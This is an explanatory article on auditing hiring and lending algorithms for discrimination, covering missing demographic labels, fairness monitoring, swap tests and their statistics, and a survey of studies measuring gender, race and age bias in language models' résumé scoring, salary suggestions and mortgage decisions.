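Every calculation so far requires knowing each applicant's group. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing labels. They expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact, because they excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race and did not count affected applicants who left it unreported.

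Missing labels can leave a group's rate very uncertain if the people who disclose their group differ from those who don't. If 400 of the 1,000 members of group B disclosed their group and 120 of those 400 advanced, their rate is 30%. But the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 600 advanced, to 72%, if all of them did.

An auditor might instead guess each person's group from a name or postcode. Wrong guesses usually mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. Suppose 70% of guesses are right in each group of the original example, and the errors are unrelated to the decisions. The people labeled A are then 70% from group A and 30% from group B, and they advance at a rate of 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%. The people labeled B advance at 36%. The impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.82, so the system passes the four-fifths rule.

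An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this. With two groups of equal size and guesses that are right with probability c, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 2c − 1. Here that factor is 0.4, so the true gap is the observed 8 points divided by 0.4, or 20 points. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use the same principle to protect privacy. In one version of their scheme, the provider randomly alters entries at a known rate before releasing its records, and the auditor corrects for the alterations.

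The correction fails if the errors are related to the decisions. For example, a system might advance 50% of applicants from one postcode and 30% from another. An auditor labels everyone in the first postcode A and everyone in the second B, and is again right 70% of the time. The labels show a gap of 20 points, but the true rates are 44% for group A and 36% for group B, a gap of 8 points. Dividing by 0.4 would increase the estimated gap from 20 points to 50.

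Official demographic data may become scarcer in the United States. Companies with at least 100 employees file annual EEO-1 reports on their workforce demographics, and in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing these and related reports. The reports describe employees rather than applicants, so they cannot replace group labels in a hiring record, but they give regulators a starting point for comparing employers.

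### Monitoring decisions as they arrive

An annual audit can also miss a change that occurs during the year, because it averages the whole year's results. Suppose a system advances 50% of applicants from each group for six months, and then an update reduces group B's rate to 30%. If equal numbers apply in each half of the year, group B's annual rate is 40%. Group A's rate is still 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.8, just high enough to pass.

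*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) presents a monitor for an outsider who sees only part of what happens. In its example, a bank decides on loan applications from people in two groups. The monitor receives each applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the applicant's credit score. After each decision, it updates a range for the difference between the groups' approval rates. This range contains the true difference with a probability chosen in advance.

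The hidden scores make such a range harder to calculate. Henzinger and colleagues model the bank and its applicants as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The visible part may lack this property, and successive observations may be related. For instance, if applicants with low scores tend to arrive in clusters, ten rejections in a row are weaker evidence than ten unrelated rejections.

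To handle this, the researchers use a version of McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an estimate is likely to stray when no single observation can change it much. They must assume that the process has settled into its long-run pattern, does not repeat in a fixed cycle, and keeps the same probabilities over time. The monitor also needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps pass before the starting state has little effect on the current one. A tighter limit gives a narrower range.

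These assumptions are demanding for an outside auditor, who may have to ask the provider for the limit on the mixing time. The monitor's guarantee also would not apply to the mid-year update, because it assumes constant probabilities. According to Henzinger and colleagues, an earlier monitor of theirs allows the system to change but must observe the system's full state. A follow-up paper, *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), covers both full and partial observation. Its method for partial observation can check a wider range of fairness properties but is slower.

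Like an annual audit, a monitor that sees only groups and decisions cannot separate the threshold system from the lottery.

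## How is a swap test run, and how many pairs does it need?

An auditor who can submit inputs can write matched pairs instead of looking for them in a hiring record, and can submit each pair as often as they like.

### From paper résumés to automated tests

A swap test of human employers is called a correspondence study. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They took real résumés from job sites, changed the schools and employers, and sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker groups. For most ads they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly chose one of each pair to carry a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%,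 with 2,435 résumés in each group.

An employer would notice two identical résumés under different names, so the four résumés for each ad had to differ. Only the random assignment made the two groups comparable on average. Software that handles each application separately can't detect a copy, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under different names. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a program called Themis that automates this kind of test. The user describes what a valid input looks like, and Themis generates random inputs, changes the protected attribute in each, and counts how often the decision changes. With two groups, the result is the flip rate.

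To save time, Themis stores the first output for each input and reuses it. This assumes that the same input always gets the same output, which is often untrue for language models.

### The procedure

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, audited medical advice from 17 language models by giving them the same patient cases under eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The steps below mostly follow their design, which deals with random outputs, and adapt it to hiring.

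1. Choose the files. If the auditor wants to estimate a rate for real applicants, the files should be a random sample of real applications or closely resemble one.
2. Build the matched pairs. Change the name and any pronouns, and leave every other character alone. Use several names per group, so that one odd name can't pass for a group effect.
3. Fix the settings at those the deployed system uses. Young and Matthews tied each hosted model to one hosting company and, where there was a choice, one numerical precision. They also switched off automatic rerouting, so that a request would fail rather than go to a different copy of the model. If real applications pass through a router, the auditor should leave it on.
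4. Mix the two versions of each file in random order, start a fresh conversation for each, and record the time. If the auditor ran all the Emily files on Monday and all the Lakisha files on Tuesday, an update on Monday night would look like discrimination.
5. Submit each version several times, to learn how often the system disagrees with itself.
6. Save every response and count the unusable ones. If the system fails to answer more often for one group, dropping the failures could hide a difference.
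7. Compare the decisions using a rule written down before the first query.

The last step guards against an auditor who tries several analyses and reports the most convenient one. Even for an honest auditor, a result near a threshold can cross it by chance. While Young and Matthews were testing their analysis program, one p-value fell from 0.064 to 0.044, crossing the usual cutoff of 0.05, even though its data had not changed. The program estimated p-values from random draws, and adding another model to the analysis had changed the draws. They raised the number of draws from 10,000 to 200,000 and gave each comparison its own set.

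A swap test of an AI system can be cheap. Young and Matthews analyzed 58,080 responses and paid $14.68 to use the hosted models. By comparison, Bertrand and Mullainathan needed ten months to send 4,870 résumés to employers.

### When a system disagrees with itself

Suppose a model ignores the file and advances each application with 50% probability. Emily and Lakisha get different decisions in half of all matched pairs, so the flip rate is 50%. But two copies of Emily's application also get different decisions half the time. The auditor therefore has to compare the flip rate with a baseline, the share of identical pairs on which the decisions differ.

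Let p be the probability that a file advances under one name and q the probability under the other. The decisions differ if the first version advances and the second fails, or the reverse:

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs under the first name differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs under the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two baselines from the flip rate leaves:

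flip rate − average baseline = (p − q)²

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and points out that a real effect adds only its square to the flip rate, so a gap of 10 percentage points adds 1 percentage point.

| Emily advances | Lakisha advances | Flip rate | Baseline, Emily | Baseline, Lakisha | Excess over average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
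| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 1 point |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25 points |

All three systems have a flip rate of 50%, even though the last one always advances Emily but rejects Lakisha half the time. An auditor who measured the baseline only with Lakisha's application would also find 50% and see nothing wrong, so auditors have to measure the baseline under both names.

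The baseline also has to come from the system under audit. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each through a medical AI agent. Its answers to the same case differed in 8.7% of comparisons overall, but the rate varied by decision, from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care up to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor the company that made it predicted its rate.

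Housing researchers used a similar method to test human landlords and agents. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* describes tests in which three people, two of them of the same race, asked about the same advertisement. Any difference in how the agent treated those two directly measured how much treatment varied by chance.

Setting a model's temperature to 0 reduces the randomness by making the model pick the most probable word every time. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this, three of the four models on their own computer gave the same answer in every run, but a model hosted by another company still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. More importantly, if applicants face a system that samples at random, an auditor who uses temperature 0 is testing a different system. A name that moves the chance of advancing from 49% to 51% hardly matters to the applicant, but at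 temperature 0 it could flip the decision every time. Taking a majority vote over five runs has the same drawback, and it removed only 39% of the disagreement between runs in the main model.

An auditor can also give both versions of a file the same seed, a number that fixes the random draws. This reduces noise on some systems, but the results can no longer be compared with the baseline, because repeats of an identical input need different seeds. In Young and Matthews's first study, swapping the patient's identity under the same seed changed one model's decision on strong opioids in 5.7% of pairs, while repeating the identical prompt under a new seed changed it in 17.9%. When both comparisons used different seeds, the rates were 19.3% for swaps and 17.9% for repeats.

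### Counting flips in each direction

The flip rate responds weakly to small effects, so an auditor should also record which group each flip favors. The auditor can then subtract the number of flips that favor one group from the number that favor the other, and divide by the number of pairs, to get the average difference between the groups' chances.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted their results by job ad. Employers favored the White-sounding names in 111 ads and the Black-sounding names in 46, and treated both equally in 1,166, mostly by calling nobody. They treated the two groups of names differently in 11.9% of ads, and the average difference was 4.9 percentage points in favor of the White-sounding names.

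If names made no difference, each of the 157 unequal results would be equally likely to go either way. We would expect about 78 or 79 in each direction, give or take 6. The actual 111 differs from that by more than five times the margin. This calculation is called McNemar's test when applied to matched pairs. It needs only one run of each version, and it remains valid however random the system is, because chance produces unequal results in both directions equally often.

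Opposite effects cancel in the average, as in the system that advances only men for warehouse jobs and only women for office jobs. Suppose a milder version advances the favored sex 60% of the time and the other 40%. With equal numbers of each job, the average difference is still 0. The flip rate is 52%, against a baseline of 48%, and an auditor could easily attribute the 4-point difference to noise. Housing researchers have debated the same problem in paired testing. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* explains that subtracting the tests that favor minority homeseekers treats them all as chance, which makes the result too small if agents deliberately steer White clients away from certain homes.

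An auditor who suspects such a pattern can divide the files by type of job in advance and test each type separately, or repeat one file until its gap becomes clear. For a single file, an 80% chance of telling a 60% rate from a 40% rate takes about 94 runs under each name. No employer would tolerate that many applications. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, calculated that ten applications per job would identify only 7–10% of the jobs where employers discriminate, though with a false alarm rate below 0.2%.

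### How many pairs?

The simplest case is a deterministic system, one that always gives the same answer to the same input. A single flip then proves that the decision depends on whatever the auditor changed. If the auditor finds no flips in n randomly chosen pairs, the highest flip rate r that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 pairs, r is about 1%. A handy approximation is 3/n, so 3,000 pairs with no flips put the limit at about 0.1%.

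Rare discrimination is therefore easy to miss. If the decision depends on race in one file out of a thousand, the probability that 1,000 random pairs all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37. Galhotra and colleagues' program, Themis, is vulnerable to this because, after a minimum number of tests, it stops once its estimated margin of error, z√[p(1 − p)/n], is small enough. Here p is the flip rate so far, n is the number of tests, and z depends on the confidence level. If there have been no flips, p and the margin are both 0, so Themis stops at the minimum. If the minimum were 100, Themis would find no flips 37% of the time in a system with a flip rate of 1%.

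For a system with random outputs, the auditor has to estimate the average difference instead. Let Δ be the smallest difference worth detecting and F the flip rate, baseline included. The number of pairs needed is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (F − Δ²)/Δ²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ (80% power).

Suppose a model ignores the file and advances 50% of one group and 55% of the other. F is 0.5 and Δ is 0.05, so the auditor needs about 1,560 runs per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples that number, and a 1-point difference would take about 39,000.

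When a system responds to the file, as most do, matched pairs are far more efficient than separate samples. Strong applications nearly always advance and weak ones nearly always fail, whatever the name, so few pairs disagree by chance. If only 10% of pairs disagree, detecting the same 5-point difference takes about 306 pairs.

The formula assumes a new file for every pair. In their first study, Young and Matthews ran six cases five times each for every identity, which made 30 pairs per comparison but only six independent cases. Running them a thousand times would have measured the models' behavior on those six cases very precisely but revealed little about other cases. With six cases, the smallest p-value their test could produce was 2/64, or 0.031, even if every case showed a difference in the same direction. Their second study therefore added 50 cases written by a clinician. An auditor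 with a fixed budget should usually add files rather than repeats.

An audit that makes more comparisons also needs more pairs, because limiting false alarms across all of them requires a stricter threshold for each. Young and Matthews compared seven identities with a White man. If such comparisons were independent and no model discriminated, seven tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 30% of the time. Young and Matthews used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on. Cen and Alur warn that the risk of a false alarm also grows over repeated audits, which is especially hard to correct for if nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be.

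### Why finding no difference does not prove equality

If an auditor runs 100 pairs through the model that ignores the file and 50 applications advance in each group, the measured difference is zero. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −11.6 to +11.6 points, so the model could still favor one group by 10 points.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the groups are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data would be unlikely under it. A provider could therefore pass by allowing very few queries. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out the opposite problem with very large audits, which will flag a gap too small for any regulator to care about.

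Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the burden of proof is on the auditor, and the provider has no reason to supply more data. If the auditor presumes that it does not comply, the provider must supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption. They criticize New York City's Local Law 144 for calling for statistical significance without specifying the presumption, since a statistically significant result can only be evidence against the starting assumption.

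In an equivalence test, the auditor first sets a margin, m, the largest acceptable difference. The test then reverses the presumption by assuming that the true difference is at least m in one direction or the other, and the system passes only if the data rule out both possibilities. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for confidence intervals, which is that the system passes at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test allows a 5% error at each end, and the true difference can't be beyond both ends at once.

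The two kinds of test can disagree, as these examples with a 5-point margin show:

| 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Shown to be within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 3 points | No | Yes |
| 1 to 4 points | Yes | Yes |
| −4 to 12 points | No | No |
| 7 to 13 points | Yes | No |

In the third row, the auditor has too little data to conclude anything. The next step depends on the purpose of the audit. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between certifying a violation, where the priority is to avoid false accusations, and screening, where it is to avoid missing a violation. A regulator preparing a lawsuit would want a result like the one in the fourth row, but a company checking its own product should investigate after a result like the third.

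Equivalence has its own sample-size requirement, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) emphasizes. If the true difference is 0, the number of pairs that gives the system an 80% chance of passing is about:

n = 8.56 × F/m²

For a 5-point margin, the test needs about 1,710 pairs if half of all pairs disagree and about 340 if a tenth do. A 1-point margin requires 25 times as many pairs in each case.

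The margin is a legal or ethical choice, and a wide margin is easy to pass. Young and Matthews allowed a difference of 1 point on a pain scale from 0 to 10, half of what doctors consider a meaningful change. They acknowledged that this was lenient and also reported results for half a point and a quarter of a point. For opioid decisions they allowed 10 percentage points. In the first study, none of the four models passed that test, even though the study found no significant difference. With only six cases, the intervals reached as far as −25 and +20 points.

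An equivalence test of the average difference can also miss effects that go in opposite directions for different types of job, so the auditor has to test each type against the margin.

### Stopping early

An auditor who pays for each query would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if the auditor repeats an ordinary test after every batch and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level raise the overall false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

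Sequential tests let the auditor check the results as often as they like. In one such test, the auditor starts with a score of 1 and ignores pairs that get the same decision. Each flip that favors the White-sounding name multiplies the score by 1.5, and each flip that favors the Black-sounding name multiplies it by 0.5. If the name makes no difference, the two kinds of flip are equally likely, so the score stays the same on average. In that case, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the audit lasts. The auditor can therefore stop and report discrimination as soon as the score reaches 20.

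If three quarters of flips favor the White-sounding name, the score reaches 20 after about 25 flips on average. If 10% of pairs flip, this takes about 250 pairs. The score would also reach 20 if the first eight flips all favored the White-sounding name. This version can detect discrimination only against Black-sounding names. To cover both directions, the auditor can keep a second score with the multipliers swapped and wait for either score to reach 40.

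### Choosing the most informative inputs

An auditor can also use fewer queries by letting earlier answers determine what to ask next. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called BAFA that does this. It estimates how much better a model ranks people or texts from one group than from another. For a hate-speech detector, the measure for each group is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

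BAFA starts by querying the audited system with a small, balanced set of texts. It then trains two small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those scores allow and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two. BAFA next queries the system with the texts that the two models score most differently, retrains the models, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

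| Audited system | Target error | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, came from a detector that the researchers deliberately made very biased. The savings also leave out the considerable computing time needed to retrain the imitators. The true gap can also fall outside the range. This happened more often for GPT-4.1 mini, which differs greatly from the small imitators, and Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range there as a working estimate.

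BAFA measures gaps between groups of different texts, so its results do not show whether changing only the protected attribute would change a decision. An auditor therefore can't use the numbers in the table as sample sizes for a swap test, but could borrow the idea of concentrating on files where a flip seems most likely. Suppose a decision depends on race in one file out of a thousand, and all of those files are among the 2% closest to the cutoff. The flip rate among these borderline files is 5%, so 59 pairs drawn from them have a 95% chance of including at least one flip. Reaching the same chance with random pairs from the whole pool would take about 3,000. The 5% rate applies only to the borderline files, so the auditor would still need a random sample to estimate the flip rate for all applicants.

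## What have swap tests of language models found?

Most language models studied with swap tests respond at least slightly to race, sex or age. The size of the effect and even the group that benefits differ from study to study.

Early results differed on which groups the models favored. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 2 model for yes-or-no decisions in 70 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan. The model tended to favor women and non-white people and to disfavor people over 60. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, and the models gave less favorable advice for names common among women and racial minorities. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) had models assess applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate disparities, with women slightly ahead, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026).

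Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found the opposite for both race and sex when they used three models to rank résumés against job descriptions. Brookings reports that men's names did better in about 52% of the tests for gender bias and women's names in 11%. White-associated names did better in 85% of the tests for racial bias.

### A study with an average gap near zero

*Automating inequality?*, a study of six widely used models, helps to explain these conflicts. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on November 16, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The study examined two stages of a job application, in which a language model writes the résumé and then a language model screens it.

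Researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labor market, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a report on a Russian technology site, the models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. The researchers assigned each applicant's gender at random and kept the other instructions the same. They then asked models to score the applicants and suggest salaries.

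Averaged over all occupations, men and women received almost the same scores. But in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where they hold more than 80%, women scored higher by about the same amount. This pattern is a much milder form of the one in the system that advances only men for warehouse jobs and only women for office jobs.

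A small difference in scores can cause a larger difference in the share of people who advance. If men's scores are spread evenly from 55 to 95 and an employer advances everyone above 75, half the men advance. If women's scores are 2 points lower, from 53 to 93, only 45% of women advance. In the researchers' simulation of a first screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations advanced 4.8 percentage points less often than men.

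The researchers also separated the writing of the résumés from the scoring. When they changed only the stated gender on a résumé, as in an ordinary swap test, the models' scores changed. The wording the models had chosen when writing the résumés also affected the scores. Résumés for women put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion.

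These differences in wording were large enough that a separate program, trained on the text after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, guessed an applicant's gender correctly 81% of the time. If half of the résumés were for women, an observer's best guess is right with probability (1 + D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the two sets of texts, so D was at least 0.62.

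Deleting names from such résumés therefore doesn't remove gender from them. An auditor who changes only the name on a fixed résumé would measure discrimination only at the screening stage. A woman whose résumé already describes her less favorably could be at a disadvantage even if the screening model passed the swap test.

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested salaries that were 1.6% lower for women than for men on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially wide pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186.

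Antipov reports that more detail about an applicant's education and experience made the résumés for men and women more alike, but the scoring was still biased. Asking the models for gender neutrality changed almost nothing. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that asking the models to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

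Carrasco Farré thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another, and recommends auditing each occupation separately. This is plausible, because a study with more male-dominated jobs would find more bias against women. Two other studies found similar patterns by occupation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) wrote more than 14,000 artificial Mexican résumés and switched the name and stated gender on each. Women's résumés scored higher for jobs such as truck driver when presented as men's, and men's résumés scored higher for jobs such as nurse when presented as women's. eWeek reports that in a study of 332,044 Indian job ads, most of the six open models tested tended to recommend equally qualified women for lower-paid roles.

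### Higher pay for men, more callbacks for women

Results also vary with the question, so occupation cannot be the whole explanation. Studies that ask the model for a salary tend to find an advantage for men, while many that ask it which applicant to select find an advantage for women.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

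Race had a less consistent effect. The researchers made 30 comparisons between racial groups for each model in the recruiter role. The difference was significant in 19 of the 30 for GPT-3.5, five for Mistral and none for Llama.

Models also advise men to ask for more money. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), researchers requested salary negotiation advice for men and women with the same qualifications. In the first 6,000 queries, which stated the person's gender, men received higher recommendations in all six combinations of occupation and age group. The researchers then signaled gender only through names, with 20,000 queries for each of four models. All four recommended more for men, but the gap varied widely.

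In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions. Nearly all favored women.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, also asked models to choose, this time between two profiles for the same vacancy. They changed the name on one profile to signal race and sex, and its graduation date to signal an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. The test covered 76 occupations and ten models whose weights are public. Each model made 121,600 choices. They listed each profile first half the time because models often favor the first applicant.

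Most of the models favored Black applicants and women, and all ten favored younger people, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. For comparison, when Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to human employers, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 points.

If many employers used such models, the same people could be rejected everywhere. Bone and colleagues counted how often at least nine of the ten models gave a profile less than a 50% chance of being chosen. This happened to 20.1% of older profiles and 14.5% of younger ones. A swap test of a single model would show that it prefers younger applicants, but not how often it rejects the same people as other models.

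The results for pay and selection may differ because a model asked for a salary repeats patterns in actual pay, which is lower for women. When asked to choose an applicant, the model may instead draw on its training to avoid discrimination. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

### Lending, medicine and personal advice

The largest gaps come from a mortgage audit, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They submitted each application twice, once with the original neighborhood's figures and once with those of a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same, so the swap changed a proxy for race without stating the applicant's own race.

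Four small models approved or denied each application and chose reasons from a standard list of nine. The researchers analyzed 15 combinations of state and racial group separately:

| Model | Example | Denied, minority neighborhood | Denied, White neighborhood | Combinations with significantly more denials for minority neighborhoods | Combinations with significantly more reasons for minority neighborhoods |
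|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | 54.7% | 34.0% | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Hispanic, New York | 50.4% | 37.3% | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Black, New York | 68.7% | 62.5% | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Black, Illinois | 49.8% | 47.5% | 2 | 12 |

The last column covers only applications that the model denied in both versions. Mistral-7B would nearly pass an audit of its decisions alone, but it usually gave the applicant from the minority neighborhood more reasons for the denial. Applicants can use those reasons to see what to fix before applying again.

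Some features of the test may have made the gaps larger than they would be at a bank. The prompt gave the neighborhood's minority population as a percentage, so the models did not have to infer it from an address. The paired neighborhoods could also differ slightly in income. Because real lenders had denied every application in the sample, it probably contained few of the strong applicants whom a model would approve in any neighborhood.

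Other lending tests used more direct signals of identity. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave a model pairs of credit applications with typically Black and typically White names and found no significant difference in approvals. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) instead labeled applicants "Black" or "white" and found that the model recommended different interest rates for the two groups. The gap was smaller for credit scores above 650. The paper describes its test as a simple illustration rather than a realistic lending test.

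*MASCA* (2025) introduces a credit-assessment system that combines several language-model agents, and tests it by switching the applicant's gender in 115 cases. The decision changed in 14 of them. This 12% flip rate is hard to interpret without a baseline.

Young and Matthews's first study of pain treatment found no significant difference between patients of different races and sexes, but it was too small to rule out large gaps.

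*AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a swap test of ten models' personal advice on 1,298 scenarios about conflicts. For the same misconduct, the models blamed men more than women and showed men less empathy. But if a man has wronged his wife, swapping the couple's genders changes the victim's gender as well as the wrongdoer's, so the models might be harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. To separate these effects, an auditor would need to test all four combinations of the wrongdoer's and victim's genders.

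### Why the results disagree

Whether a test states the applicant's gender or signals it with a name can reverse the result. When a name replaced the stated gender in the PNAS study, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with wide pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 tended to suggest higher pay for them.

Some studies also change several signals at once. In Keita and colleagues' main test, the male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptive words, such as "technical" for the man and "understanding" for the woman. To separate the effect of the descriptive words from that of the other signals, the researchers combined male names, titles and pronouns with the female version's descriptive words, and the reverse, in 300 of the résumés.

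The male wording of the descriptions alone raised the salary estimate in every case, by 1.03% to 2.85%. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the total gap. The rest came from words that an employer might consider relevant to the job, so the gap in the main test overstates the effect of gender alone.

The same experiment shows how a model can pass under one prompt and fail under another. The prompt for the ordinary recruiter described someone who often relies on intuition under time pressure and has no formal training in avoiding bias. The prompt for the senior HR expert described someone with fairness training who uses standardized methods. The table gives the change in estimated salary when a male name, title and pronouns replaced female ones and the rest of the résumé stayed the same:

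| Model | Ordinary recruiter | Senior HR expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | −0.19% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +0.45% (not significant) |
| Llama | +1.33% | +1.99% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +0.47% (not significant) |

The male signals added a statistically significant $1,208 when DeepSeek was prompted to act as a recruiter, but only $403, which was not significant, when it was prompted to act as a senior HR expert. Mistral's effect was also significant only in the recruiter role. This does not show that the expert prompt removes the bias, because a test with only 300 résumés could miss a real effect, and part of the difference between the two prompts may be chance. Llama's estimated effect was larger in the expert role, so the expert prompt is not a reliable remedy.

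Smaller changes to a prompt can also change the measured gap. In the main test, the researchers told Llama, in the recruiter role, to base its estimate on the applicant's name and pronouns. The male versions received $362 more on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers told Llama to consider the entire profile, the gap rose to $2,082, even though it received the full résumé both times. Most of the other models showed a larger gap when told to focus on the name.

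*BiAxisBias* (2026) measured the effect of wording more directly by putting the same question to eight models in five equivalent ways. The models changed their answers in 17.1% of cases, and each model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points. Some of this variation is random. When the researchers asked the identical question three times, 6.3% of answers changed, compared with 10.5% when they used three different wordings.

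But rewording does not always change the direction of a bias. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), six models judged moral dilemmas involving people from different demographic groups. The researchers reworded the question in three ways, and decisions against the person described still outnumbered decisions in that person's favor in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and wording.

The form of the answer also affects the size of the gap. Rozado found a clear preference for women when models chose between two applicants, but only a negligible one when they rated each applicant separately. For example, suppose a model consistently scores a résumé 8.0 out of 10 under a woman's name and 7.9 under a man's, a difference of about 1%. An employer who interviews everyone above 7 would treat the two applicants alike, while one who interviews only the top scorer would pick the woman every time.

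*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models general questions about workplace topics in twelve languages, wording each question in two opposite ways. All ten leaned toward hiring older workers, whereas all ten models in Bone and colleagues' test leaned toward younger ones when they had to choose between profiles. The two studies used different sets of models, but the contrast suggests that a model's answer to a general question about age is a poor guide to how it will treat a résumé with an early graduation date.

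Bone and colleagues also found that post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, can change which applicants it favors. They compared each model with its base version, which has only learned to predict text. On average, post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point gap in favor of younger applicants. Its race gap changed from 6.5 points against Black applicants to 1 point in their favor.

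Two models from the same developer, or two versions of one model, may therefore give opposite results. This could partly explain why Wilson and Caliskan found a strong preference for white-associated names while newer models lean toward Black applicants, although Wilson and Caliskan also used a different kind of ranking.

### Bare models and finished products

For models released in the past year or so, the evidence is strongest on gender and pay. Several studies that signaled gender in different ways found that models suggest slightly lower pay for women. There is also good evidence that the direction of bias in screening scores varies by occupation. The evidence on race is more mixed, and the 20-point gap in mortgage denials comes from a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The studies do not support a general claim that language models favor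 men or white people, or that newer models have stopped responding to identity.

Swap tests also give little reason to rely on telling a model to be fair. Agarwal and colleagues tried three fairness instructions, including one that barred the model from considering the neighborhood's demographics. None consistently reduced the gaps, and some widened them. Karvonen and Marks (2025) likewise found that simple anti-bias prompts failed once the test included realistic details about the employer.

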